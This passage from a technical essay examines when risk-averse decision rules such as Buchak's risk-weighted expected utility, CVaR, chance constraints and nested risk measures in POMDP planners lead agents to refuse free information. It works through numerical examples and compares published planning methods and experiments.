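| 65% | 81.3% | Accept | 0.08 |
| 85% | 93.0% | Accept | 2.66 |
| 100% | 100% | Accept | 4.90 |

If the agent took a look that is 60% accurate, it would accept the project after a good result and decline it after a bad one. It would then lose 10 with probability 0.12 and gain 10 with probability 0.42. Before looking, the agent values this plan at −10 + 0.88² × 10 + 0.42² × 10 = −0.49. Doing nothing is worth 0, so it refuses the look.

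In this problem the agent refuses free looks that are between about 51% and 64% accurate. Less accurate looks never change its choice, and more accurate ones mislead it too rarely for it to refuse them. This fits Buchak's observation, reported by Campbell-Moore and Salow, that refusals occur when the evidence is reasonably informative but not too decisive.

### Every departure from expected utility

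Rules other than Buchak's also lead agents to refuse free information. *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) showed that these refusals follow from any violation of the independence condition, one of the assumptions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility.

Independence requires an agent that prefers gamble B to gamble A also to prefer "B if an event happens, otherwise C" to "A if the event happens, otherwise C", where C is any third gamble and the event has a known probability. In the lottery, the event is drawing one of the first 11 tickets. A is a sure $1,000, B is a 10/11 chance of $2,000, and C is another sure $1,000. The agent with r(x) = x² violates independence because it prefers B to A but prefers the combination with A to the one with B.

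Wakker offers such an agent a free report on whether the event has happened. The agent can foresee that it will choose B if it learns that the event has happened, so accepting the report amounts to choosing the combination with B. It prefers the combination with A, which it can choose only by declining the report, so it declines.

An agent maximises expected utility if it can compare all gambles, its preferences are transitive and continuous, and it satisfies independence. Among agents that meet the first three conditions, therefore, only expected-utility maximisers accept free information in every possible problem. Conversely, Good's theorem shows that expected-utility maximisers always accept it.

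The result shows only that each of the other agents would refuse free information in at least one problem. Refusals may be rare, and the agent may not give up much to avoid the information. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, points out that Wakker's construction also needs a single event to determine the outcomes of both combinations. If each combination had its own die, the agent could learn both results and pick the combination whose die had come up well. It might then want the information even though it violates independence.

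### A refusal under CVaR

CVaR violates independence too. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. Every act yields 0 in bad conditions. In good conditions, a safe act yields 4 and a risky act yields 3 or 9 with equal probability. The agent maximises CVaR at q = 0.75, which is the average of the worst three-quarters of the outcomes. It can learn for free whether conditions are good before it chooses.

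| | Safe act | Risky act |
|---|---|---|
| Score before any news | (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4) ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 | (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 3) ÷ 0.75 = 1.00 |
| Score after good news | 4.00 | (0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 9) ÷ 0.75 = 5.00 |

Without the news, the agent takes the safe act. After good news it would take the risky one, and after bad news its choice makes no difference. Hearing the news first therefore gives it the payoffs of the risky act, which score 1.00 when evaluated before the news arrives. The agent would give up as much as 0.33 in payoff to avoid the news. These scores are calculated by applying CVaR once to the final payoff, and nested CVaR would score the plans differently.

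The switch happens because CVaR leaves out the best quarter of the outcomes, by probability. Before the news, the payoff of 9 has a probability of exactly one quarter, so it does not count. Good news raises its probability to one half, and half of that probability then counts.

In this example, only moderately risk-averse agents refuse the information. If q is above 0.8, the agent takes the risky act whether or not it hears the news. If q is below 0.6, it does not switch to the risky act after good news. If q is between 0.6 and 0.8, it would switch after good news, so it avoids the news.

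CVaR can also make an agent refuse information that would lead it to a very large gain. If the payoff of 9 were 1,000, the risky act would still score 1.00 beforehand, so the agent would still pay up to 0.33 not to learn that conditions were good. Buchak's own theory rules out this indifference to the size of a gain. It requires the function r to be strictly increasing, so that an improvement in any possible outcome makes a gamble better, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. CVaR does not meet this requirement, because its r is flat up to 1 − q. Agents that do meet it may still refuse free information, as the lottery shows.

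### Committing to a plan

An agent that can commit to a plan before it looks never does worse with free information. A plan assigns an act to each possible observation, and the agent can always choose a plan that ignores the observation and does what it would have done anyway. Its best plan with the information is therefore at least as good as its best plan without it. This holds for Buchak's rule and for CVaR at any level, provided the agent scores whole plans in advance. The agent in the lottery can listen to the news and still take its sure $1,000, and the CVaR agent can keep its score of 1.33.

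Philosophers call this resolute choice. The refusals above depend on sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what it will prefer later and treats that as fixed. Wakker also assumes sophisticated choice. He allows that his decision maker might like to settle her later choice in advance, but she has no way to do so in his problem.

Committing to a plan in advance removes the harm but does not necessarily give the agent a reason to gather information. In both examples the best plan ignores the information, so the information is worth nothing and any fee would deter the agent. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that resolute choice restores the rule that one should always gather free evidence, though they call the restoration somewhat trivial.

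The agent must also keep to its plan even if it would choose differently when it reapplies its objective. Once the agent in the lottery learns that its ticket is one of the first 11, it must take $1,000, although it now values the risky option at 1,652.9. A planner that reapplies the same rule to the remaining choices after every observation would drop the plan and gamble. If it had not foreseen this, it would have accepted the information as harmless and ended up with the gamble it had valued at only 990.1.

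Irving LaValle, in the same set of commentaries, argues that agents who violate independence should choose whole plans in advance, and that Wakker's result supports this. He also warns that planning this way makes decisions much harder to analyse. The number of plans is the number of acts raised to the power of the number of possible observations, so an agent with four acts and ten possible observations has 1,048,576 plans. An expected-utility maximiser can avoid most of this work by solving the last decision first and replacing it with its certainty equivalent. LaValle notes that this shortcut can give the wrong answer when independence fails, because the value of one part of a problem may depend on what could have happened in the others.

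The philosopher Rachael Briggs makes a similar criticism of risk-weighted expected utility. She also argues that sophisticated choice cannot show that Buchak's agents are rational over time. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that either sophisticated or resolute choice can show this, and that her agents can still simplify their decisions in natural ways. But she accepts that her critics have identified some drawbacks of the theory.

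### Refusing evidence as bad inquiry

Another reply, which Campbell-Moore and Salow attribute to Buchak, is to separate practical from epistemic rationality. An agent that refuses free evidence may choose well given its goals and still be a poor inquirer. If so, defenders of risk-weighted expected utility can agree that something is wrong with avoiding evidence.

Campbell-Moore and Salow test this reply with an agent that cares only about the accuracy of its credence in some claim X (the probability it gives to X). A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, −(v − x)², where x is the credence and v is 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false. Under this measure, a risk-neutral agent expects its own credence to score better than any other. Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that, under any measure with this property, such an agent also expects relevant evidence to improve its score.

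The Brier score does not suit an agent with r(x) = x². If its credence is 0.9, it would rate a credence of 0.81 as the more accurate one, so it would disagree with its own opinion. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore require a measure by which the agent rates its own credence best. For r(x) = x², they give

accuracy = −(v − x)² ÷ max(x, 1 − x)

In one example, an agent's credence in X is 0.65. A piece of evidence is equally likely to raise it to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6.

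| Case | Probability | Accuracy with the evidence | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is false, evidence favours X | 15% | −0.700 | −0.650 |
| X is false, evidence opposes X | 20% | −0.600 | −0.650 |
| X is true, evidence opposes X | 30% | −0.267 | −0.188 |
| X is true, evidence favours X | 35% | −0.129 | −0.188 |

Under Buchak's rule, these figures give −0.470 with the evidence and −0.455 without it. By its own weighting of the possibilities, the agent expects to be less accurate about X if it looks, so it refuses the evidence even though accuracy is its only goal. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that such a case exists for every differentiable r with r(x) < x. These cases arise when the credence is not 0.5 and the evidence moves it only a little, and they need not involve a practical decision.

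This is a strong reply to Buchak if an agent should weigh possible gains and losses in accuracy the way it weighs any others. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that it should, because on Buchak's theory an attitude to risk is part of how an agent pursues any goal. But their measure of accuracy then has to depend on the agent's attitude to risk, so two agents with the same credence in the same truth can receive different accuracy scores. They acknowledge that this undercuts some of the appeal of Buchak's theory, which comes from keeping risk attitudes separate from utilities.

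A designer does not have to settle this dispute, because they can judge a machine's beliefs by their average Brier score, whatever rule the machine uses to choose actions. The evidence in the example improves that score slightly, from −0.2275 to −0.2250.

### Does refusal count against the objective?

Wakker instead treats the refusals as an argument for independence, and therefore for expected utility, because he thinks a theory of rational choice should never lead anyone to decline free information. LaValle agrees, and suspects that people are tempted to violate independence mostly because they have described the outcomes badly. For example, someone who takes the sure $1,000 may be trying to avoid the regret of having turned it down and ended up with nothing. If that regret is counted as part of the outcome, the choice may be consistent with expected utility.

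Buchak rejects this solution in her reply to Briggs and to Richard Pettigrew. She concedes that Pettigrew can consistently redescribe the outcomes so that her agents maximise expected utility, but objects that the new utilities do not correspond to anything the agent prefers. In one example, his method changes the utilities of an act's worst and best outcomes from 3 and 6 to 5.1 and 2.4. Subtracting 3 from every original utility leaves the agent's preferences between acts unchanged, but the method then gives 0 and 1.2, reversing the order of the new utilities.

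Wakker also assumes that refusing free information is irrational, which David Kelsey questions in the commentaries. Kelsey imagines a person who may carry a gene that causes death at around 40, and who declines a test because she does not want to live with the knowledge. Wakker replies that if the result affected neither her actions nor her utility, she should be indifferent to the test. If knowing would make her miserable, the misery belongs in the description of the outcome, and the test is not free information. He admits that this defence may look circular, since it lets him explain away any refusal of free information by pointing to a hidden harm.

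Some aversion to information may have more to do with timing. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) starts from experiments suggesting that people are more risk-averse when they see a risk resolve gradually. It models a decision maker who does not follow expected utility and prefers to learn everything at once. Such a person could object to an early partial report even if it would not change any choice.

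If a designer wants the highest CVaR of the final payoff, the agent in the CVaR example should refuse the news, because refusing achieves 1.33 and accepting achieves 1.00. Accepting would do worse because the agent would later switch to the risky act. The problem is that the agent applies the same rule before and after the news, and the two applications disagree.

### Limits on the probability of failure

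Engineers often express caution as a chance constraint instead of a weighting. The agent maximises its average payoff while keeping the probability of some bad event below a set level. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which information has negative value under such a constraint, and perfect information is worth even less than a sample.

In a simple example, a plant earns its operator 10 on each day it runs. On 8% of days, it has a hidden fault that will cause an accident if it runs. The operator bears none of the harm, but a rule forbids running the plant when the probability of an accident, given what the operator knows, exceeds 10%.

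| What the operator learns each day | Days on which the plant may run | Average daily earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 10.0 |
| Result of a test that detects half of the faults and gives no false alarms | 96% | 9.6 |
| Whether there is a fault | 92% | 9.2 |

The test is worth −0.4 a day to the operator and perfect information is worth −0.8, so the operator would give up more to avoid perfect information than to avoid the test. An agent that follows Buchak's rule or CVaR never refuses perfect information. The operator refuses it because the operator's rule allows an 8% risk as long as nobody knows which days it falls on.

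Applying the limit to the whole plan would remove the operator's reason to avoid information. Running the plant every day has an accident probability of 8%, which is within the limit whatever the operator learns, so the operator would keep its earnings. But it could then knowingly run the plant on days when an accident was certain, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

Blau's example started a long dispute. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, separated what Blau called a dilemma into two parts: both values are negative, and perfect information has the lower one. Morris and Thompson (1981) compared chance constraints with models that penalize corrective action, and judged chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, was still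 discussing how hard it is to explain the value of information under chance constraints.

Building and maintenance rules can create the same incentive. *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) studies a risk-neutral manager who must decide whether to repair an asset such as a bridge. A failure would cost the manager three times as much as a repair, so she would choose to repair only if the probability of failure exceeded one third. Society puts the cost of failure at ten times that of a repair, so it requires a repair whenever the probability exceeds 10%.

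Suppose the manager puts the probability at 9%. Her expected loss is 3 × 0.09, or 0.27 times the cost of a repair. A free inspection is equally likely to change the probability to 7% or 11%. At 7% her expected loss falls to 0.21, but at 11% she must repair, and her loss is 1. Her average loss after the inspection is 0.605, so she would pay up to about a third of the cost of a repair to avoid the inspection.

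Pozzi and colleagues calculate that, just below the limit, their manager would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid a noisy inspection, and up to 35% to avoid one that is almost irrelevant. Just above the limit, she would pay up to 56% for the noisy inspection, because it might release her from the duty to repair. Unlike the plant operator, she would welcome a perfect inspection, because she bears enough of the cost of failure to want to repair an asset she knows will fail.

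The manager refuses the information solely because of a rule that depends on what she believes, not because she is averse to risk. Pozzi and colleagues see a similar incentive in the law, which usually punishes recklessness more severely than negligence. Someone who avoids learning about a danger may be only negligent, while someone who knows about it and carries on is reckless.

They propose changing the manager's costs so that she wants to do what the rule requires. In their example, a penalty for failure of about four times the repair cost, combined with a 30% subsidy for repairs, would lead her to choose repair at a 10% probability of failure. The calculation sets the expected penalties equal to the expected subsidies. The rule is then unnecessary, and free information can no longer hurt her. She would still value an inspection at only 70% of its value to society, so they also suggest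 subsidizing inspections.

Information can also have negative value when one person decides whether to gather it and another acts on it. *Quantifying the benefit of SHM* (Verzobio, 2019) considers an owner who decides whether to install structural health monitoring and an operator who uses its data. Monitoring can have negative value if the two differ in their attitude to risk, which could not happen if one rational agent made both decisions.

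In an example from the one-look problem, the owner and the operator both maximise expected utility, but the owner is risk-neutral and the operator has CARA utility with a = 0.05. Without a look, the operator accepts the project, which is worth 4 on average to the owner. A free look that is 65% accurate lowers that value to 3.5, because the operator declines after a bad result. A bad result leaves a 56% chance of success, which is enough for the owner but below the 62% the operator requires. The owner would therefore pay up to 0.5 to keep the result from the operator.

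## What planning models count as risk

Two planners with the same beliefs and level of risk aversion can still value a look differently. In a POMDP, rewards depend on hidden states and arrive over many steps, and the label "risk-averse" does not specify which of these uncertainties the planner counts as risk. Suppose two planners both maximise CVaR at q = 0.4 in the one-look problem. Depending on how they compute rewards, one may give up as much as 2.5 units of reward for a perfect look, while the other would give up as much as 1.5 to avoid it.

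### Past rewards

A planner that is averse to risk in its total reward usually has to consider the rewards it has already received, whereas a risk-neutral planner can ignore them because they add the same amount to the total whatever it does next.

Suppose the driver of an electric car wants to arrive before the battery runs out. One of two routes is clear and the other is jammed, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the clear one. The clear route uses 4 units of charge, the jammed one uses 12, and checking the traffic uses 1. With 4 units left, checking would leave too little charge for either route, so she guesses and arrives half the time. With at least 5 units but fewer than 12, she should check first, because then she will certainly arrive. With 13 or more, checking makes no difference. Her belief about the traffic is the same in every case, so she can't decide whether to check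 based on that belief alone.

In *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations*, Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2016) study agents with this kind of objective, maximising the probability that the total cost stays within a budget. Their planner's belief covers pairs of a hidden state and a remaining budget. If the driver can read her battery gauge, every pair she considers possible has the same remaining budget, but if she can't, the remaining budget is hidden too. Hou and colleagues point out that papers on POMDPs often don't say whether the agent can observe its costs.

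This objective is sensitive to risk but not always averse to it. An agent with 5 units left would choose an even chance of using 4 or 100 units over using 6 for certain, because only the gamble can keep it within budget.

Marecki and Varakantham showed in 2010 how to plan in a POMDP with a utility function over the total reward. For each hidden state, an ordinary POMDP planner stores a number, the value of following some plan from that state. Their method, functional value iteration, instead stores a function of the reward accumulated so far.

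Bäuerle and Rieder treat the general case in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent minimises the certainty equivalent of its total cost, for any increasing function U. They convert the problem into a fully observed one with a larger state, which includes the joint probability distribution of the hidden state and the accumulated cost.

The distribution has to be joint because the hidden state may have affected past rewards. Suppose a state is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agent has already lost 10 if it is bad and nothing if it is good, but has not seen which happened. It can now take a bet that pays 5 if the state is bad and loses 5 if it is good. A CARA agent with the same 50–50 belief but without this history would decline, since the bet is fair and adds risk. This agent accepts, because the bet leaves it exactly 5 down in either state,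 while its certainty equivalent without the bet is −6.20 (with a = 0.1).

With CARA utility, the agent can summarize this history in an adjusted belief. It multiplies the probability of each state by the average of exp(−a × past reward) in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, the factor for the bad state is exp(1), or 2.72, so the agent plans as if that state had a probability of 73%. *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024) uses a similar list of numbers, one for each hidden state, and calls it a risk belief.

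### Averaging before measuring risk

The reward R(s, a) for an action depends on the hidden state s, and a planner can handle this in two ways. It can measure risk jointly, over every combination of hidden states and rewards that might occur. Or it can first replace the reward with its average under the current belief,

R(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a)

and then measure the risk of whatever uncertainty is left. A risk-neutral planner gets the same answer either way, because averaging in two stages gives the overall average. This is why the standard way of solving a POMDP, which treats the belief as if it were an observed state, can use R(b, a). With a risk measure, the order matters.

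In the one-look problem, the project pays 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 otherwise. At q = 0.4, a joint planner scores a plan by its average over the worst 40% of outcomes. If it accepts the project without looking, those outcomes are the 30% chance of losing and a further 10% chance of winning. The score is (0.3 × −10 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.4 = −5, so without a look the planner declines and gets 0. With a perfect look, it gets 0 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.7, which scores (0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. The look is worth 2.5 because the planner would otherwise get 0.

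A planner that averages rewards before applying CVaR values accepting without looking at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Its model treats this 4 as certain, so CVaR leaves it unchanged. If the planner looks, it will learn either that the project is good, which is worth 10, or that it is bad, which is worth 0. The CVaR of this gamble is again 2.5. The planner therefore accepts the project without looking, although the actual CVaR of doing so is −5.

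| q | Score after a free perfect look | Joint score for accepting without looking | Price of the look, measured jointly | Price of the look, averaging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | −5.00 | 2.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −10.00 | 0 | −4.00 |

When the planner measures risk jointly, the price rises with risk aversion until the default action switches from accepting to declining at q = 0.6, and then falls. CARA agents show the same pattern. With averaging, the default action never switches, and the price falls as soon as the planner becomes risk-averse.

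A planner that scores each final act by its average reward never values a look before a single final choice more than a risk-neutral agent would. Without the look, it makes the same choice as a risk-neutral agent and gives that choice the same value. To value looking first, it applies CVaR to the average rewards it might expect after the look, and CVaR is never higher than the mean.

A planner that averages over the hidden state before measuring risk leaves out the risk that comes from not knowing that state. Making an observation adds no uncertainty about the project, but it turns existing uncertainty about the state into uncertainty about what the planner will observe, which the planner does count as risk. As a result, the planner can refuse even a free observation that reveals the state perfectly. An ordinary CVaR agent would never do that, though it may refuse a free observation that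 could mislead it.

Averaging can also make an agent prefer to refuse free information, which Good's theorem rules out for expected-utility maximisers. If a CARA agent applies its utility function to the averaged reward, it assigns a value of 4 to accepting without looking, whatever its risk aversion. The certainty equivalent of taking a free perfect look falls below 4 once the risk-aversion coefficient a exceeds about 0.26, so the agent refuses the look. The theorem doesn't apply because the agent isn't maximising the expected utility of the rewards it will actually receive.

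Averaging is correct in some situations. Suppose the agent could sell the project, before anyone knew its outcome, to a risk-neutral buyer who would pay its average value. The agent would then have a sure 4, and a public look before the sale would turn this into a gamble on the price. Averaging is also harmless when rewards depend only on things the agent can observe. But it is wrong for an inspection robot deciding whether to drive onto ice of unknown strength, because the robot will fall through if the ice is weak, regardless of the average value its planner gave the move.

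### Which planners average

In Marecki and Varakantham's paper, one equation uses the average reward under the belief, while a later lemma splits the calculation by hidden state. The two are not equivalent when utility is concave, so an agent built from the equation could value gathering information differently from one built from the lemma. Hou and colleagues' version of the method also splits the calculation by hidden state, and for each state it subtracts the action's cost in that state from the budget.

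The model with hindsight observation also measures risk jointly. Its agent maximises the entropic risk measure of its total reward, which is the CARA certainty equivalent when the agent is risk-averse. The agent has to act without seeing the hidden states, but it can review them at the end of each training episode, which makes it possible to learn the model efficiently.

In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) study an agent that sees the current state but doesn't know the probabilities that govern what happens next. This is a POMDP in which the unknown probabilities are the hidden part of the state, and the agent learns about them by acting. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR once to the total reward, so the measure covers both the agent's uncertainty about the true probabilities and the chance of bad outcomes under them.

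Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty*, average first. They work with coherent risk measures, a family that includes CVaR, and minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. Their objective initially refers to the costs in the actual states, but the equation they use to solve a POMDP is

V(b) = min_a { c(b, a) + γ × ρ[V(b′)] }, where c(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) c(s, a)

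Here γ is the discount factor, b′ is the next belief and ρ is the risk measure. The immediate cost c(b, a) is an average over hidden states, and ρ applies only to uncertainty about the next belief.

Pariente and Indelman make the same choice in two 2026 papers. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* uses the equation above with CVaR as the risk measure. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* applies CVaR once to the whole sum, but each term in the sum is still an average cost under the belief at that step. Its motivating example is an automated trader that is meant to avoid large losses and whose state consists of current asset prices. If the trader can see the prices and its gains depend only on them, averaging over the belief changes nothing. Averaging does matter in problems like the one-look problem,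 where all three of these formulations would refuse the perfect look at q = 0.4 without discounting.

| Work | Rewards that depend on the hidden state | How it applies the risk measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bäuerle and Rieder | Kept separate | Once, to the total |
| Hou and colleagues | Kept separate | Once, to the total |
| *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* | Kept separate | Once, to the total |
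| Rigter and colleagues | Kept separate | Once, to the total |
| Ahmadi and colleagues (2019) | Averaged | Afresh at every step |
| Pariente and Indelman, iterated CVaR | Averaged | Afresh at every step |
| Pariente and Indelman, accelerated evaluation | Averaged | Once, to the total |

These objectives, unlike expected free energy, do not reward information for its own sake. Gathering information is valuable to these agents only for its effect on later rewards, so an error in how the planner measures those rewards also distorts the value it assigns to that information.

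### Applying CVaR at every step

The property in the last column of the table also affects the value of a look. Nested CVaR works backwards from the final step, and at each step it replaces the uncertain value of what follows with its CVaR. Pariente and Indelman chose nested CVaR because the equations for optimising a single CVaR of the total are hard to solve in practice.

Nested measures are also time-consistent. As Ahmadi and colleagues explain, this means that if two plans have the same costs up to some future time, and the first is at least as good as the second from then on, the first is also at least as good now. Applying CVaR once to the total cost does not guarantee this.

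An agent can also apply CVaR once and keep to its plan, but it then has to adjust the level q as it goes. Chow and colleagues developed a method for this in 2015, and Rigter and colleagues extended it to agents that are learning the model. The method treats CVaR as planning for the worst model that an adversary can create by multiplying each probability by at most 1/q. This limit applies to the whole history, so if the adversary has already made a history more likely, it can change what follows by less, and the planner continues at a level closer to 1.

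The earlier example of refusal under CVaR at q = 0.75 shows how much these methods can differ. In good conditions, the safe act yields 4 and the risky act yields 3 or 9 with equal probability, and in bad conditions both yield 0.

With the adjustable level, the adversary raises the probability of bad conditions from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the probability of good conditions to 1/3. After good news, the planner uses a level of 0.5 instead of 0.75, so the safe act scores 4, the risky one scores 3, and the planner stays with the safe act. With nested CVaR, the planner uses 0.75 again after good news and chooses the risky act, which scores 5. Before the news, the possible scores are therefore 5 and 0, which give a combined score of (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 5) ÷ 0.75 = 1.67, compared with 1.33 for choosing without the news.

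| How the planner uses CVaR at q = 0.75 | Act after good news | Value of the free news |
|---|---|---|
| Once, adjusting the level to keep to its plan | Safe | 0 |
| Once, but reapplied at the same level after the news | Risky | −0.33 |
| Nested | Risky | 0.33 |

Nested CVaR therefore makes this agent give up reward to get information that another CVaR agent would give up reward to avoid. But it can also make an observation harmful when the observation can't affect any decision.

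Suppose an agent will receive a prize of 10 with probability 0.75 and has nothing to decide. At q = 0.5, CVaR averages the worst half of the outcomes, which is a 25% chance of no prize and a 25% chance of the prize, so the score is 5. Now suppose the agent first receives a signal that half the time shows it will certainly win and otherwise leaves its chance at 50%. After the good signal, the score is 10. After the bad one, the worst half of the outcomes is all no prize, so the score is 0. Before the signal, the agent therefore faces an even chance of 10 or 0, and CVaR again averages only the worst half, so the overall score is 0.

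The signal has not changed the prize or the agent's chance of winning it, but the agent would give up as much as 5 to avoid the signal. A signal that fully revealed the outcome would leave the score at 5. Like the people in Dillenberger's model, who prefer to learn everything at once, this agent dislikes learning in stages.

If the planner also averages rewards over the belief, as Pariente and Indelman do, the signal instead lowers the score from 7.5 to 5. Without the signal, the prize is worth its average of 7.5, but the signal gives that average an even chance of becoming 10 or 5.

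Repeated observations can make the effect much stronger. A single CVaR at level q lets the adversary multiply the probability of any complete history by at most 1/q. Nested CVaR allows this factor at every step, so the total multiplier can reach 1/qⁿ after n steps. At q = 0.5, an unlucky history can become 1,024 times as probable after ten steps. An agent that observes often may therefore become far more pessimistic than q suggests, only because its model has more steps at which it can receive information.

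### The tiger problem under four objectives

These choices all arise in the version of the tiger problem where the agent must eventually open a door. The table gives the best plan at q = 0.05 among those in which the agent listens until one side leads by a fixed amount.

| What the planner maximises | Best lead | Chance of opening the tiger's door |
|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 3 | 0.5% |
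| CVaR of the actual total reward | 4 | 0.1% |
| CVaR of the total of belief-averaged rewards | 2 | 3.0% |
| Nested CVaR of belief-averaged rewards | 1 | 15% |

Three of these four planners use CVaR at the same level. One of the three listens more than a risk-neutral agent, and the other two listen less. The planner that listens least of the four applies a risk measure at every step.

That planner stops after one hearing because it counts the risk of listening but not the risk of opening a door. After one hearing, opening the more promising door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, and the planner treats this average as a sure amount. If it listens again, there is a 25.5% chance that the second hearing will contradict the first and return it to where it started. Because q is 5%, which is smaller than 25.5%, nested CVaR evaluates listening again by this case alone. By this measure,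 listening again gains nothing, so the planner opens a door that has a 15% chance of hiding the tiger.

Lowering q can't make such a planner listen more. Opening a door has the same value at every q, because the planner averages over where the tiger is, but the value of continuing to listen can only fall as q falls. The planner waits for a lead of three when q is between 1 and about 0.55, a lead of two when q is between about 0.55 and 0.30, and a lead of one below that. Combining nested CVaR with averaged rewards always discourages looking in problems where the agent can look as often as it likes, at a penalty each time, and then makes one final choice.

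### What the experiments measured

Experiments with these planners mostly report costs, tail losses and computing time, so they give little direct evidence about how often the agents look.

Hou and colleagues come closest to studying information itself. They generated random problems with two actions in each state and set the budget relative to the cost of the shortest path to the goal. They compared agents that could observe their costs with agents that could not. An observed cost can help an agent work out which state it was in. The table shows the settings in which their search algorithm solved all 50 problems both with and without observed costs.

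| States | Budget ÷ shortest-path cost | Chance of success, costs hidden | Chance of success, costs observed | Computing time, costs hidden | Computing time, costs observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 16.0% | 16.3% | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| 100 | 1.50 | 20.5% | 21.4% | 3.9 s | 8.7 s |
| 50 | 1.50 | 20.8% | 21.2% | 2.6 s | 7.1 s |

Observing costs raised the chance of success by less than one percentage point and at least doubled the computing time. The direction of the improvement follows from Good's theorem, because the probability of staying within a budget is the average of a utility that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the size of the improvement depends on the problem. In a simulation of taxi drivers based on real data, the average chance of success was 31.7% with or without observing costs, although the search finished only half of those problems within the ten-minute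 limit.

The agents in this comparison received the extra information automatically. The experiment therefore measures how useful the information was, not whether the agents would have chosen to gather it. It also used the same type of objective throughout and included no risk-neutral agent.

Other experiments do compare risk-averse planners with risk-neutral ones. Pariente and Indelman adapted three existing planning algorithms to nested CVaR and report lower tail risk than the risk-neutral versions on standard test problems. In *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) add limits on nested risk, which could apply to fuel or energy use. They report that path planners with coherent risk measures coped better with uncertain surroundings and with collisions that could end a mission. Neither result shows a change in how much information the agents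 gathered, because an agent can reduce its tail losses by gathering more information, taking a safer route or doing less.

In their paper on accelerated evaluation, Pariente and Indelman speed up planning by using a simplified model to rule out actions that can't be the best. They report large reductions in computing time and say their bounds reliably distinguish safe policies from dangerous ones. Here "safe" refers to the CVaR of belief-averaged costs. If an action looks safe only because the planner has averaged over a hidden danger, calculating the same quantity faster won't correct the mistake.

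Sampling error can also affect how accurately a risk-averse planner values gathering information. A planner that estimates CVaR from simulations relies mainly on the worst outcomes, so it needs more simulations for the same accuracy. One of Pariente and Indelman's error bounds for nested CVaR contains a factor that grows with each further step of planning. With three steps left, moving from q = 1 to q = 0.1 makes that bound about 65 times wider for the same number of simulated outcomes. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors may be much smaller.

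The best experimental evidence on averaging comes from Rigter and colleagues, although they average over possible models instead of rewards. In their betting game, an agent starts with 10 units of money and plays six rounds. In each round it can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units, if it has enough. It doesn't know its chance of winning a round, but its prior gives an average chance of 10/11. They compared their planner, which accounts for uncertainty about this chance, with one that applies CVaR to a single average model, running each 2,000 times.

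| Planner | Average of the worst 3% of results | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at q = 0.03, over possible models and luck | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| CVaR at q = 0.03, with the average model | 0.00 | 15.72 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.00 | 59.36 |

The planner with the average model lost everything in its worst 3% of runs. Rigter and colleagues explain that this planner underestimated the chance of losing repeatedly. In the average model, the chance of losing any round is 1/11 and the rounds are independent, so the chance of losing the first three is 0.08%. Under the actual prior, a loss is evidence that the odds are bad, so it makes further losses more likely. That raises the chance of losing the first three to 3.5%, which is too high to ignore at q = 0.03.

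They also tested a car that has to reach its destination on four types of road, without knowing how long each type usually takes. The reward is 80 for arriving, minus the travel time. At q = 0.2, the average of the worst fifth of results was 27.76 for their planner, 20.42 for the planner that applies CVaR to the average model, and 21.46 for the risk-neutral planner. Applying CVaR to the average model therefore protected against bad journeys no better than ignoring risk.

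This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the planner with the average model also plans as if it had nothing to learn. The risk-neutral planner does update its beliefs as it drives, which may be why it did about as well.

The results also don't show whether risk aversion changed how much the agents learned. An agent that never bets finishes the betting game with exactly 10, so we can't tell from the cautious planner's score whether it learned anything about its odds. In the driving problem, the car learns about a type of road by using it, so the number of road types each planner tried would directly measure how much information it gathered. The main results give rewards and computing times instead.

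## Whether trained agents check before they act

The planners considered so far compute the best plan for an explicitly written objective. A language model that edits code or orders supplies usually has no such objective. Its developers train it on text and then on rewards for good answers and finished tasks, so only experiments can show whether it gathers information before it acts.

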